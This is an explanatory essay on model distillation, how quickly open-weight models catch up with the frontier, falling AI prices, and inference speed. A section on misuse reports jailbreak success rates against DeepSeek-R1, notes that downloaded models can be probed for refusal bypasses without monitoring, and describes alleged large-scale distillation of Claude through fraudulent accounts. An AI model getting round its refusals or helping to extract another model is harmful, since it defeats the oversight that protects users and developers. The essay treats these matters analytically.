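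DeepSeek had long avoided outside investors, but in June 2026 it raised about $7.4 billion, and by July it was planning another round at a valuation of about $74 billion. The Indian Express attributed the fundraising partly to the rising cost of chips, data centres and specialist staff. As one would expect from Amodei's argument, efficient training has not kept DeepSeek's own spending down.

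## Distillation of large models into small ones

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on answers from its larger ones. In this technique, called *distillation*, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The student usually does somewhat worse than its teacher but is easier to run, so it can move the price-performance frontier but not the capability frontier. Possible exceptions depend on what the student learns from.

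### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Rich Caruana and his collaborators compressed a large group of models into a single small one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean later developed the idea further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and called it distillation. They observed that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain information. A model that recognizes a photo of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times the probability it gives "carrot". The label "BMW" in the training data doesn't contain this information.

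A language model computes a score, z, for every possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

T is the *temperature*, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher has to continue "She put the milk in the", and only three words are possible:

| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
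|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| cupboard | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| volcano | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

Suppose the student starts with equal scores, so each word has a probability of 33.3%. Training changes each score in proportion to the gap between the target probability and the student's own. If the student learns from a sentence that ends in "fridge", the target is 100% for "fridge" and zero for the others, so the scores for "cupboard" and "volcano" fall by the same amount. If the target is instead the teacher's probabilities at T = 3, the gaps are +33 points for "fridge", −9 for "cupboard" and −24 for "volcano", so even one example starts to teach the student that a cupboard is a more sensible place for milk than a volcano.

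The student's error on these *soft targets* is −Σ p_i log q_i, where q is the student's probability at the same temperature. In the example, the error falls from 1.10 at the start to 0.83 when the student matches the teacher exactly. If the correct answer is also known, Hinton and colleagues' method combines two errors:

L = (1 − α) × T² × (−Σ p_i log q_i) + α × (−log q*).

Here q* is the student's probability for the correct answer at a temperature of 1, and α sets how much the correct answer counts. They generally got the best results when it counted for much less than the teacher's probabilities. Raising the temperature to T divides the corrections from the teacher by about T², or nine in the example, and the T² in the formula makes up for this. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

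Hinton and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a small network made 146. When the small network also learned from the large network's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training set. After they corrected a setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits, which showed, for example, which 2s looked a little like a 3.

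### Learning from a teacher's written answers

A company can rarely use soft targets from a competitor's model, because it usually receives only text and the two models may divide that text into different tokens. The simpler method is to collect the teacher's written answers and fine-tune the student to predict them one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the word "distillation" inaccurate for this method, but most people now use it that way.

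A large set of answers contains much of the same information as the probabilities. If the teacher in the example completed the sentence 1,000 times, it would write "fridge" about 950 times, "cupboard" 47 times and "volcano" twice. The student needs many more examples to learn the probabilities from answers than from soft targets, but the developer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones before training the student on them.

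DeepSeek used this method to train six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a partly trained version of R1 wrote several answers to each reasoning question, and the researchers kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, partly from V3's training data. Creating the whole set took 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000 at the rental price they assumed. They then trained the six models on the 800,000 examples, going through the set two or three times, without reinforcement learning.

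| Model (% correct) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Mixed mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
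| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 57.5 |
| R1, 671 billion (37 billion used per token) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 32.9 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests. DeepSeek's researchers called it remarkable that a model of this size could outperform "the best closed-source models", but it did so only in mathematics and only against models that don't reason at length. OpenAI's o1 did far better than the smallest student on the competition problems, and GPT-4o solved nearly twice as many programming problems. The two smallest Qwen students also started with an advantage in mathematics, because DeepSeek built them from versions of Qwen that specialize in it.

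The larger students distilled from R1 mainly save memory. The 32-billion-parameter student needs about a twentieth as much memory as R1, so it can run on far cheaper machines. But it does almost as much arithmetic, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while the student uses all of its own. The 70-billion-parameter student does nearly twice as much arithmetic as R1. The 7-billion-parameter student saves arithmetic as well as memory, doing about a fifth as much as R1.

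### Distillation compared with trial and error

DeepSeek also tried to get a similar result without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for over 10,000 steps, using the kind of trial-and-error training that had produced R1-Zero. The model wrote 512 answers per step, or more than five million in total. It then scored 47.0% on the mathematics competition and 40.2% on programming problems, compared with 72.6% and 57.2% for the student of the same size that had learned from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. On the easier MATH-500 test, the gap was only about three points.

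A likely reason is that trial and error works only when some trials succeed. R1-Zero's training compared 16 answers to each question. If a model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 is only 15%. In the other 85% of cases, all the answers are equally wrong, so comparing them doesn't help the model learn to solve the problem. A teacher model that can solve the problem supplies a complete solution.

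Smaller models did even worse on their own. Early in the project, DeepSeek's trial-and-error training of models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on competition mathematics. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models of that size can benefit from the method, however. DeepSeek later applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics, which scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. But the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer Qwen model.

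Small models can therefore perform reasoning that they are poor at discovering. Distillation looks cheap because somebody has already paid for the discovery. The $10,000 for the training examples excludes the cost of developing R1 and V3, which R1 needed.

Size still limits how much a student can learn. The MATH-500 score falls by only 10 points between the 32-billion-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter students, but the score on programming problems falls by 40. Epoch AI's newsletter says it would be surprising if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of abilities. It adds that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, and that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Ordinary users may not notice the difference, since people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred the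 larger model only about 56% of the time.

### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

None of R1's six students beat it on any of the tests in the table. But *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes in its account of earlier research that a student as large as its teacher can match or beat it. A student can also learn from several teachers at once. In a speech-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained ten models separately and averaged their predictions, which raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single student, the same size as each of the ten, learned from the average and scored 60.8%.

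R1's own training included a step like this. After the partly trained version had written its answers, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and retrained it on the 800,000 examples. The retrained model solved 33.2% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, up from 30.4% for the earlier version, and 81.4% of the medium ones, down from 81.8%. These differences are small enough to be partly noise, but they fit the idea that a student can beat its teacher on a narrow set of tasks if it learns only from the teacher's successes.

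The potential gain from filtering answers is bigger than that. R1 solves 79.8% of the competition problems on an average attempt, and 90.0% of them at least once in 64 attempts. A student that learned perfectly from the correct answers could in principle score 90% with one attempt per problem. It would outscore its teacher at a small fraction of the cost, but it wouldn't advance the capability frontier, because R1 could already solve the same problems with enough attempts.

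To improve further, a distilled model needs to learn from something other than its teacher. DeepSeek's researchers reported that reinforcement learning after distillation significantly improved the models, though they left the details to others. They also concluded that moving past the current limits of intelligence might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A distilled model can at least be a cheap starting point for that work.

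A distilled model can also produce training data with less computation than its teacher. R1's 7-billion student needs about 19% as much arithmetic per token as R1 and succeeds on 55.5% of attempts at the competition problems. If the two models write answers of the same length, the student produces about 3.7 times as many correct answers for the same amount of computation. A developer with an automatic checker could pick out the correct answers and use them to train other models. Most of them would be solutions to the easier problems, but a developer trying to advance the frontier needs solutions to hard ones.

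Distillation probably helps companies that are behind more than it helps the leaders. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates, with little confidence, that learning from a stronger model's outputs can cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of broad capability several-fold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, although distillation was only part of its training. Some of the leading companies have about ten times as much computing power as their followers. If distillation cut a follower's needs by a factor of four, the follower would still have a 2.5-fold disadvantage.

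Epoch AI sees distillation mainly as a way to catch up, and thinks a company with less computing power could overtake the leaders only by developing better methods of its own. But a company that has caught up is better placed to overtake them. Distillation also gives the leaders less time to profit from each new model before someone sells a cheaper imitation. That could push them to release models faster or make expensive training runs less attractive, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

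### How quickly frontier performance spreads

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to its text as reproduced by the Longterm Wiki. Such a chip can run models with up to about 40 billion parameters, which includes R1's 32-billion-parameter student but not R1 itself, which is far larger. The estimate is over a year old, but it is the latest measurement on consumer hardware listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

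Open-weight models lag less when those too big for a home computer are included. In October 2025, Epoch AI put their average lag at three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months since January. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, give or take several points, which is between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in November 2025. The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, was six to seven months behind.

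These lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make the four-month lag nearly eight months. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and some hosts may run them badly.

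No one knows how much of this catching up comes from distillation. Open-weight developers also invent methods, copy published ones and buy more chips, and the lag reflects the combined effect of all of these.

### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

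| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged by Anthropic | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use for software agents, programming, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming and tool use for software agents |

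Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence, but outsiders can't check this because the evidence is mostly in Anthropic's own records. Its post includes no response from the accused companies. DeepSeek's earlier denial about V3's training data was about answers from OpenAI's models, not Claude's.

Anthropic calls distillation itself legitimate and says that leading developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusations for Fortune, described them as part of a long dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

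The figures suggest very different effects on the three companies. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1, so copying Claude's answers seems unlikely to account for much of its progress. Using Claude to grade answers could have helped more, since a few good judgements can improve how a company trains on many answers of its own. MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times the size of the R1 set. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, compared with the roughly 4 billion needed to distill R1. It agrees with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that this much data could meaningfully improve a model.

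Anthropic goes further and claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It uses this claim to defend chip export controls. Its figures show an attempt to copy Claude, but not how much the resulting models improved. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving makes it plausible that MiniMax benefited substantially. It also suggests that the three companies would still need a lot of computing power and their own reinforcement learning.

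According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, any company that sells a frontier model also gives its competitors a better model to distill, whatever it has promised about the pace of AI. The company could prevent this by selling the model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or by keeping it private. Either choice would reduce the income that pays for the next model.

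### Why small downloadable models matter for misuse

A harmful task has a fixed level of difficulty, so a model that can do it is still dangerous after a better one comes out. The risk of misuse depends on whether a model is good enough for the task and who can run it without supervision. If models that run on home computers stay about a year behind the frontier, every dangerous ability will reach them about a year after it appears at the frontier, unless it needs a large model.

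A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, close accounts and add filters, but it can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's computer, or recall that copy. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, 85.9% of R1's responses were unsafe when testers used prompts designed to get round its refusals, compared with 4.3% when a separate risk-control system was in place. People who download R1 don't get that system unless they build one. Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, which is plausible because a student model learns to refuse requests only if its training includes refusals. Users of a downloaded model can also try to get round its refusals as many times as their hardware allows, without anyone monitoring their failed attempts.

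Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model behind the frontier, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is much more capable than the models that ran on a gaming chip in 2025, so this is evidence about open-weight models more than about small ones. By the 2025 estimate, though, models with similar abilities might run on home computers in 2027.

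Political estimates of the lag can go out of date quickly. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks didn't establish whether China had caught up in cyberattack capabilities, and the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI measured in October was still within Amodei's range.

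Small models hold less factual knowledge than large ones, which limits some kinds of misuse. Distillation also transfers a way of reasoning more easily than it transfers facts. A small student model may therefore be more useful for writing malicious code, which an attacker can test immediately, than for work that requires obscure scientific knowledge and where mistakes don't show up quickly.

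## OpenAI's o3 price cut and the falling price of a fixed capability

A distilled model is cheaper than its teacher, but it is a different model and usually slightly worse. OpenAI's o3 price cut is a cleaner example of a fixed capability getting cheaper, because OpenAI said the model had not changed. On 10 June 2025 it cut the price of o3, a reasoning model on sale since April, by 80%. Input tokens fell from $10 to $2 per million and output tokens from $40 to $8 (Willison, 2025).

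### Whether o3 stayed the same

Customers had reason to be suspicious, because a company can make a model cheaper to run by *quantizing* it, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits. This can make the model's answers slightly worse. In a comment that Willison quoted the next day, Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, denied that the company had done this: "Not quantized. Weights are the same." Sanders added that OpenAI would have sold a changed model under a new name.

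An outside group, ARC Prize, also checked o3's performance. In April, its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) had reported that o3 solved 41% of one set of reasoning puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize's benchmarks confirmed consistent performance after the price cut, according to Ground News' *OpenAI announces 80% price drop for o3, it’s most powerful reasoning model* (2025). A retest on puzzles would reveal a much weaker model but could miss a small decline or one limited to, for example, long documents. Still, Sanders's denial was specific, and if it was false, any customer with a private test could have exposed it.

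It is less clear how OpenAI could afford the cut. Adam Groth, an OpenAI employee, thanked the engineers who had been optimizing inference. Neowin (2025) pointed to competition, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had offered nearly the same performance at a quarter of the cost. Both explanations may be right. The new price was a fifth of the old one, so OpenAI had been charging at least five times what o3 cost to run, had made o3 cheaper to run, had begun to sell it at a loss, or some combination of these.

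The cut moved the price-performance frontier for only some customers. For prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, Google charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Gemini, compared with $2 and $8 for o3. If both models use the same number of tokens, a task with I input tokens and O output tokens is cheaper on o3 when 2I + 8O < 1.25I + 10O, or when O is more than three-eighths of I. Short questions that needed long reasoning were now cheaper on o3, but summarizing long contracts in a paragraph was still cheaper on Gemini.

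The price cut did not move the capability frontier. But OpenAI released a stronger model, o3-pro, on the same day, so comparing what its customers could do before and after 10 June would mix the effect of the cut with that of the new model.

### Claude Opus 4.5, cheaper and better at once

Price cuts on an unchanged model seem rare. Gundlach and colleagues examined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found only one proprietary model whose token prices changed. Companies more often launch a better model at a lower price.

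Anthropic did this in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5. It charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of the $15 and $75 that Opus 4 had cost in June. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, one early customer says Opus models had always been the best but "cost prohibitive in the past". Another was offering Opus in its Notion Agent for the first time. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but their comments fit the access effect well, since they knew about a stronger model and used a weaker one because of the price.

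Opus 4.5 was also more capable. Anthropic claimed the best results of any model on tests of real software engineering, and its testers said that tasks that had been near-impossible for Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier were now feasible. A customer who automated something new that winter may have needed the lower price, the better model or both.

Opus 4.5 also shows why token prices can mislead. At medium effort it matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. Suppose Sonnet 4.5's output tokens cost $15 per million, as Sonnet 4's did. Each Opus token then cost two-thirds more, but the bill for output was 60% lower. At its highest effort, Opus 4.5 scored 4.3 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 with 48% fewer tokens, which would make its output bill 13% lower. (Opus's input tokens were dearer as well, so the saving on the whole bill was probably smaller.)

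### How to price a fixed capability

If most of the fall in prices comes from new models, tracking any one model's price will miss most of it. The usual method is to choose a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. The venture capital firm a16z did this in 2024 with a test of general knowledge and found that prices at a fixed score fell roughly tenfold a year. In 2025, Epoch AI extended the method to six benchmarks and found that the price per token of matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores and tests, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

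Gundlach and colleagues priced whole tests instead of tokens. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest prices on offer, which they recovered from archived web pages, and fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

to the models on the price-performance frontier, where t is time in years. The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), which makes a rise from 90% to 95% count for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. Since the equation holds the score fixed, β₂ gives the trend in price among equally good models, and the price is divided by e^(−β₂) each year.

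In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They compared models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, took a different approach, which statisticians have long used for computers. Zhu estimated one capability number, θ, for each model from 4,605 benchmark scores, matched these to a collection of 21,024 posted prices, and fitted

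log(price per token) = α + β × θ + δ_t.

Here β is the premium buyers pay for capability, and δ_t shows how high prices were in month t for a model of given capability. Unlike the other methods, this one uses every model with a price and a score, including those no careful buyer would choose.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall | $1 of use a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | about three years to 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold | 11 cents to a tenth of a cent |
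| Gundlach and colleagues | a whole test, frontier models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3-fold (science), 11.7-fold (mathematics), 4.7-fold (software) | 19, 9 and 21 cents |
| Emberson and Roodman | a test question, cheapest route | since 2023 | 13-fold | 8 cents |
| Zhu | tokens, all models with scores | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) | 60 cents |

The ranges around these figures are wide. Gundlach and colleagues' 90% interval for software runs from a 32-fold fall in price to a rise of almost 50%. Zhu's 95% interval runs from a fall of 10% a year to a fall of 59% a year.

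### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the difference comes from measuring price per token instead of per task, because reasoning models use many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts this and adds that the earlier estimate was probably unusually vulnerable to models trained to do well on the tests.

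A price per token, such as Zhu's, can also understate how much the cost of a fixed capability has fallen. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token cost around three times as much, but the total cost was about a third as much.

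Prices also fall fastest for new capabilities. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on science questions, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The average price decline will therefore be much steeper when measured over hard, recent targets than over easy, old ones.

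The estimated rate of price decline depends heavily on the start date. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford figure that the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or more than 280-fold. That is about 19-fold a year. But OpenAI made a tenfold cut in March 2023, when it began selling gpt-3.5-turbo at $2. From then until October 2024, the price fell about 8-fold a year.

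Zhu's index fell just as unevenly. Half of its fall happened in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. It didn't fall from January to July 2026. This unevenness doesn't contradict Emberson and Roodman's rate of 13-fold a year, which is an average from 2023.

Single examples are even less reliable. Roodman and Bye calculate that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, fell 725-fold in under 18 months, from $0.30 a question with o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released o3-mini that day and o3 in April. Either the example uses o3-mini or the fall took about 15 months.

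The remaining gap between Zhu's results and the others comes partly from which models each study includes. When Gundlach and colleagues included dominated models, the yearly price drop they found on the science test shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. But model selection can't explain the whole gap, because the per-token price of even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the capability required.

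Zhu's result also depends heavily on the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale behaved differently for newer models, perhaps because the questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the yearly fall in price from 59% to 32%. This is because the index also depends on how much better one model is than another, which differs between the two sets of benchmarks.

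The estimates of 5-fold to 13-fold annual price declines are the most relevant ones for a buyer whose work resembles a benchmark and who switches models whenever a cheaper one appears. Few companies buy this way. Zhu also tracked each model's own price from month to month and found that these prices fell by only about 7% a year, so a customer who stayed with one model saw almost none of the decline.

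### List prices and production costs

These are all estimates of what sellers charge. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, before competition and better engineering bring the price down. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* correctly concludes that the cost of producing the capability need not fall at the same rate as the price. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies have been losing money, so investors may be paying for part of the decline. List prices also leave out private discounts for large customers, which may have grown or shrunk.

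Open-weight models offer a rough check on how much of the price decline comes from shrinking markups, because anyone with the chips can sell access to them and competition should keep markups low. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on the science test, open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year, close to the 5.3-fold for all models. In mathematics, open-weight prices fell 4.7-fold a year, compared with 11.7-fold for all models, which suggests that shrinking markups account for a good part of the faster decline.

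Better chips explain only a little of the price decline. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues made a similar correction, for hardware costs falling 30% a year, and attributed the remaining improvement, about 3-fold a year, to better methods. Those methods include distillation and mixtures of experts, so this part of the decline reflects real technical progress.

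### When cheaper tokens make a task dearer

Suppose a company replaces a model priced at $10 per million output tokens with one priced at $5. The old model uses 20,000 tokens on a typical task, while the new one reasons for longer and uses 60,000.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.30 |
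| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Expected cost per success | $0.40 | $0.375 |

The token price has halved, but the cost per attempt has risen by half. Whether the company is better off depends on the success rate. If the company can recognize a failure and try again, it now pays slightly less for each finished task. But if the old model had already succeeded 80% of the time, the cost of each success would have risen from 25 cents to 37.5 cents.

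Real bills depend on more than one token price. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for software agents, which reread the same files at every step, using the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. At low effort, output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 54% of the cost, so halving the output price alone would cut the bill by about 27%. Input that the model had already processed made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost. Zhu's index assumes three input tokens for every output token, but these agents used about 27.

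A low-effort setting can also cost more than it saves, because the agent may fail more often. Given only the raw report of one bug, the agent fixed it in 47% of attempts at low effort and 99% at high effort.

Zhu tried to measure how the price of a completed task had changed across the market but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The first version of the paper reported a result, which Zhu withdrew in the November 2026 revision. The token counts came from a single round of measurements in the summer of 2026, and Zhu also had to apply them to earlier months.

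### Whether lower prices raise total use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found new uses for cheap steam power. Microsoft's Nadella invoked this argument, known as the Jevons paradox, after R1's release. It is a stronger claim than the ordinary rule that people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. If an answer takes a fifth of the computing power it used to, total computing use rises only if people ask for more than five times as many answers.

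*Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported several signs of such an effect during the price war of that summer and autumn. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, told clients that falling token prices were increasing both use and total spending. The bank Morgan Stanley expected cheap Chinese models to raise demand for computing. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models, use of DeepSeek's new V4.1-Flash rose 172% in a week.

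All of these sources have a commercial interest in AI. Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley do business with investors who are heavily invested in it, and OpenRouter earns more when people use more tokens. The OpenRouter figure is also weak evidence about total use, since customers may have switched from another model. Zhu's figures for 56 models on OpenRouter in 2025 are consistent with that explanation. The price of a given capability fell about 86% a year, or 95% when models were weighted by use. The weighted decline may be larger because buyers moved to better deals, which they could do without buying more in total.

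Spending on computing bears more directly on Jevons's claim. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work*, a set of research summaries, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending was growing fourfold a year. It also estimates that the industry's capacity to run software agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. So the price of a given capability has fallen while total spending on computing has risen, as Jevons would predict.

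But cheaper models are not the only possible cause. Better models can do more things that people will pay for, and Anthropic's spending includes training. The strong form of the claim is plausible for AI as a whole but unproven for any particular price cut. OpenAI's records of o3 use before and after June 2025 would be a better test, because the model stayed the same. Even then, some of the new use probably came from customers of GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, because the cut brought o3's price down to match it.

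### What a pure price cut changes

After the o3 price cut, a user spending $100 a month on output tokens could buy 12.5 million instead of 2.5 million. The user could take on more tasks or make more attempts at a hard one, though extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and the user can tell when it has. A user who already had all the o3 output they wanted just saved money.

The price cut made o3 worth using for more tasks. The price of a 4,000-token answer fell from 16 cents to 3.2 cents, ignoring input. A shop that gains 10 cents from each answered customer email would have lost money using o3 for such answers on 9 June and made money two days later. Millions of such decisions can change how much work AI does, even though the model could already do each task.

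The most capable system stayed as capable as before, and the cost of using the best system has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on their three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. People with small budgets are therefore less able to afford the current best, even though last year's best result keeps getting cheaper.

A price cut can still affect the next model by changing the seller's revenue and the number of chips available for training. Suppose OpenAI had cut the computing needed for each o3 token by 80%, the same as the price. If use then tripled, o3 would need only 60% as many chips as before, which would free the rest for training, but it would also bring in only 60% as much revenue. If use grew tenfold, both revenue and the chips needed to serve customers would double. OpenAI would get spare chips or extra revenue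 from o3, but not both. If it had instead cut the price by accepting a smaller markup, the result would be worse for training, because triple the use would require three times the chips and still bring in 40% less revenue.

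## Faster generation and what it lets a model do

Anthropic and OpenAI offer output from the same model several times faster for a higher price per token. Unlike a price cut, which lets a customer buy more answers, this makes each answer arrive sooner. If a task has a deadline, the extra speed can determine whether the model succeeds.

### Why models write slowly

A language model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip reads all the model's *active* parameters (the ones used for that token) from memory, which usually takes far longer than the arithmetic.

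Suppose a model has 40 billion active parameters of one byte each, or 40 gigabytes, and runs on a chip that reads 8 terabytes per second from memory, about as fast as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Generating a token requires reading all of these parameters once, which takes 40/8,000 of a second, or 5 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most 200 tokens per second. Each token also takes about two operations per parameter, or 80 billion in total. If the chip does 4,000 trillion operations per second, these take only 0.02 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

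An operator can raise the limit by spreading the model over several chips, which read their shares of the parameters at the same time. Eight chips could read the 40 GB in about 0.6 milliseconds. But they also have to exchange results in every layer, so the real gain is smaller.

The August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro had 49 billion active parameters and produced 78.1 tokens per second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. At one byte per parameter, the memory bandwidth of a single Blackwell chip would allow up to 163 tokens per second. A likely reason for the difference is that many customers share DeepSeek's chips.

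Models process prompts much faster than they generate answers. All the tokens of a prompt already exist, so the chip can process many of them each time it reads the parameters.

### Sharing a chip among users

A chip that is nearly always waiting for memory can serve more users at little extra cost, so operators group requests into a *batch*. At each step, the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to generate the next token for every user in the batch. It must also read each user's key-value cache, the stored results from earlier tokens, so a larger batch makes every step longer.

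Suppose each user's cache takes up 0.5 GB and the chip costs $4 an hour:

| Users in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 ms | 198 | 198 | $5.63 |
| 48 | 8 ms | 125 | 6,000 | $0.19 |
| 240 | 20 ms | 50 | 12,000 | $0.09 |

A smaller batch reduces *latency*, the time each user waits, but also reduces *throughput*, the total number of tokens the chip produces per second. Cutting the batch from 240 users to 48 makes each user's output 2.5 times faster and doubles the cost of a token. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their fast modes at about these multiples of speed and price. The match is partly luck, since the cache size is invented, but the example shows how a company could sell the same model at two speeds.

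The table applies to models in which every token uses the same parameters. In mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's, different users' tokens go to different experts, so processing a larger batch also requires reading more of the parameters.

### Drafting several tokens at once

*Speculative decoding* is another way to use the chip's idle arithmetic capacity. A small, fast *draft model* proposes the next few tokens. The large model can check them all in one pass because they already exist, like the tokens of a prompt, so the chip reads the large model's parameters only once for the whole group.

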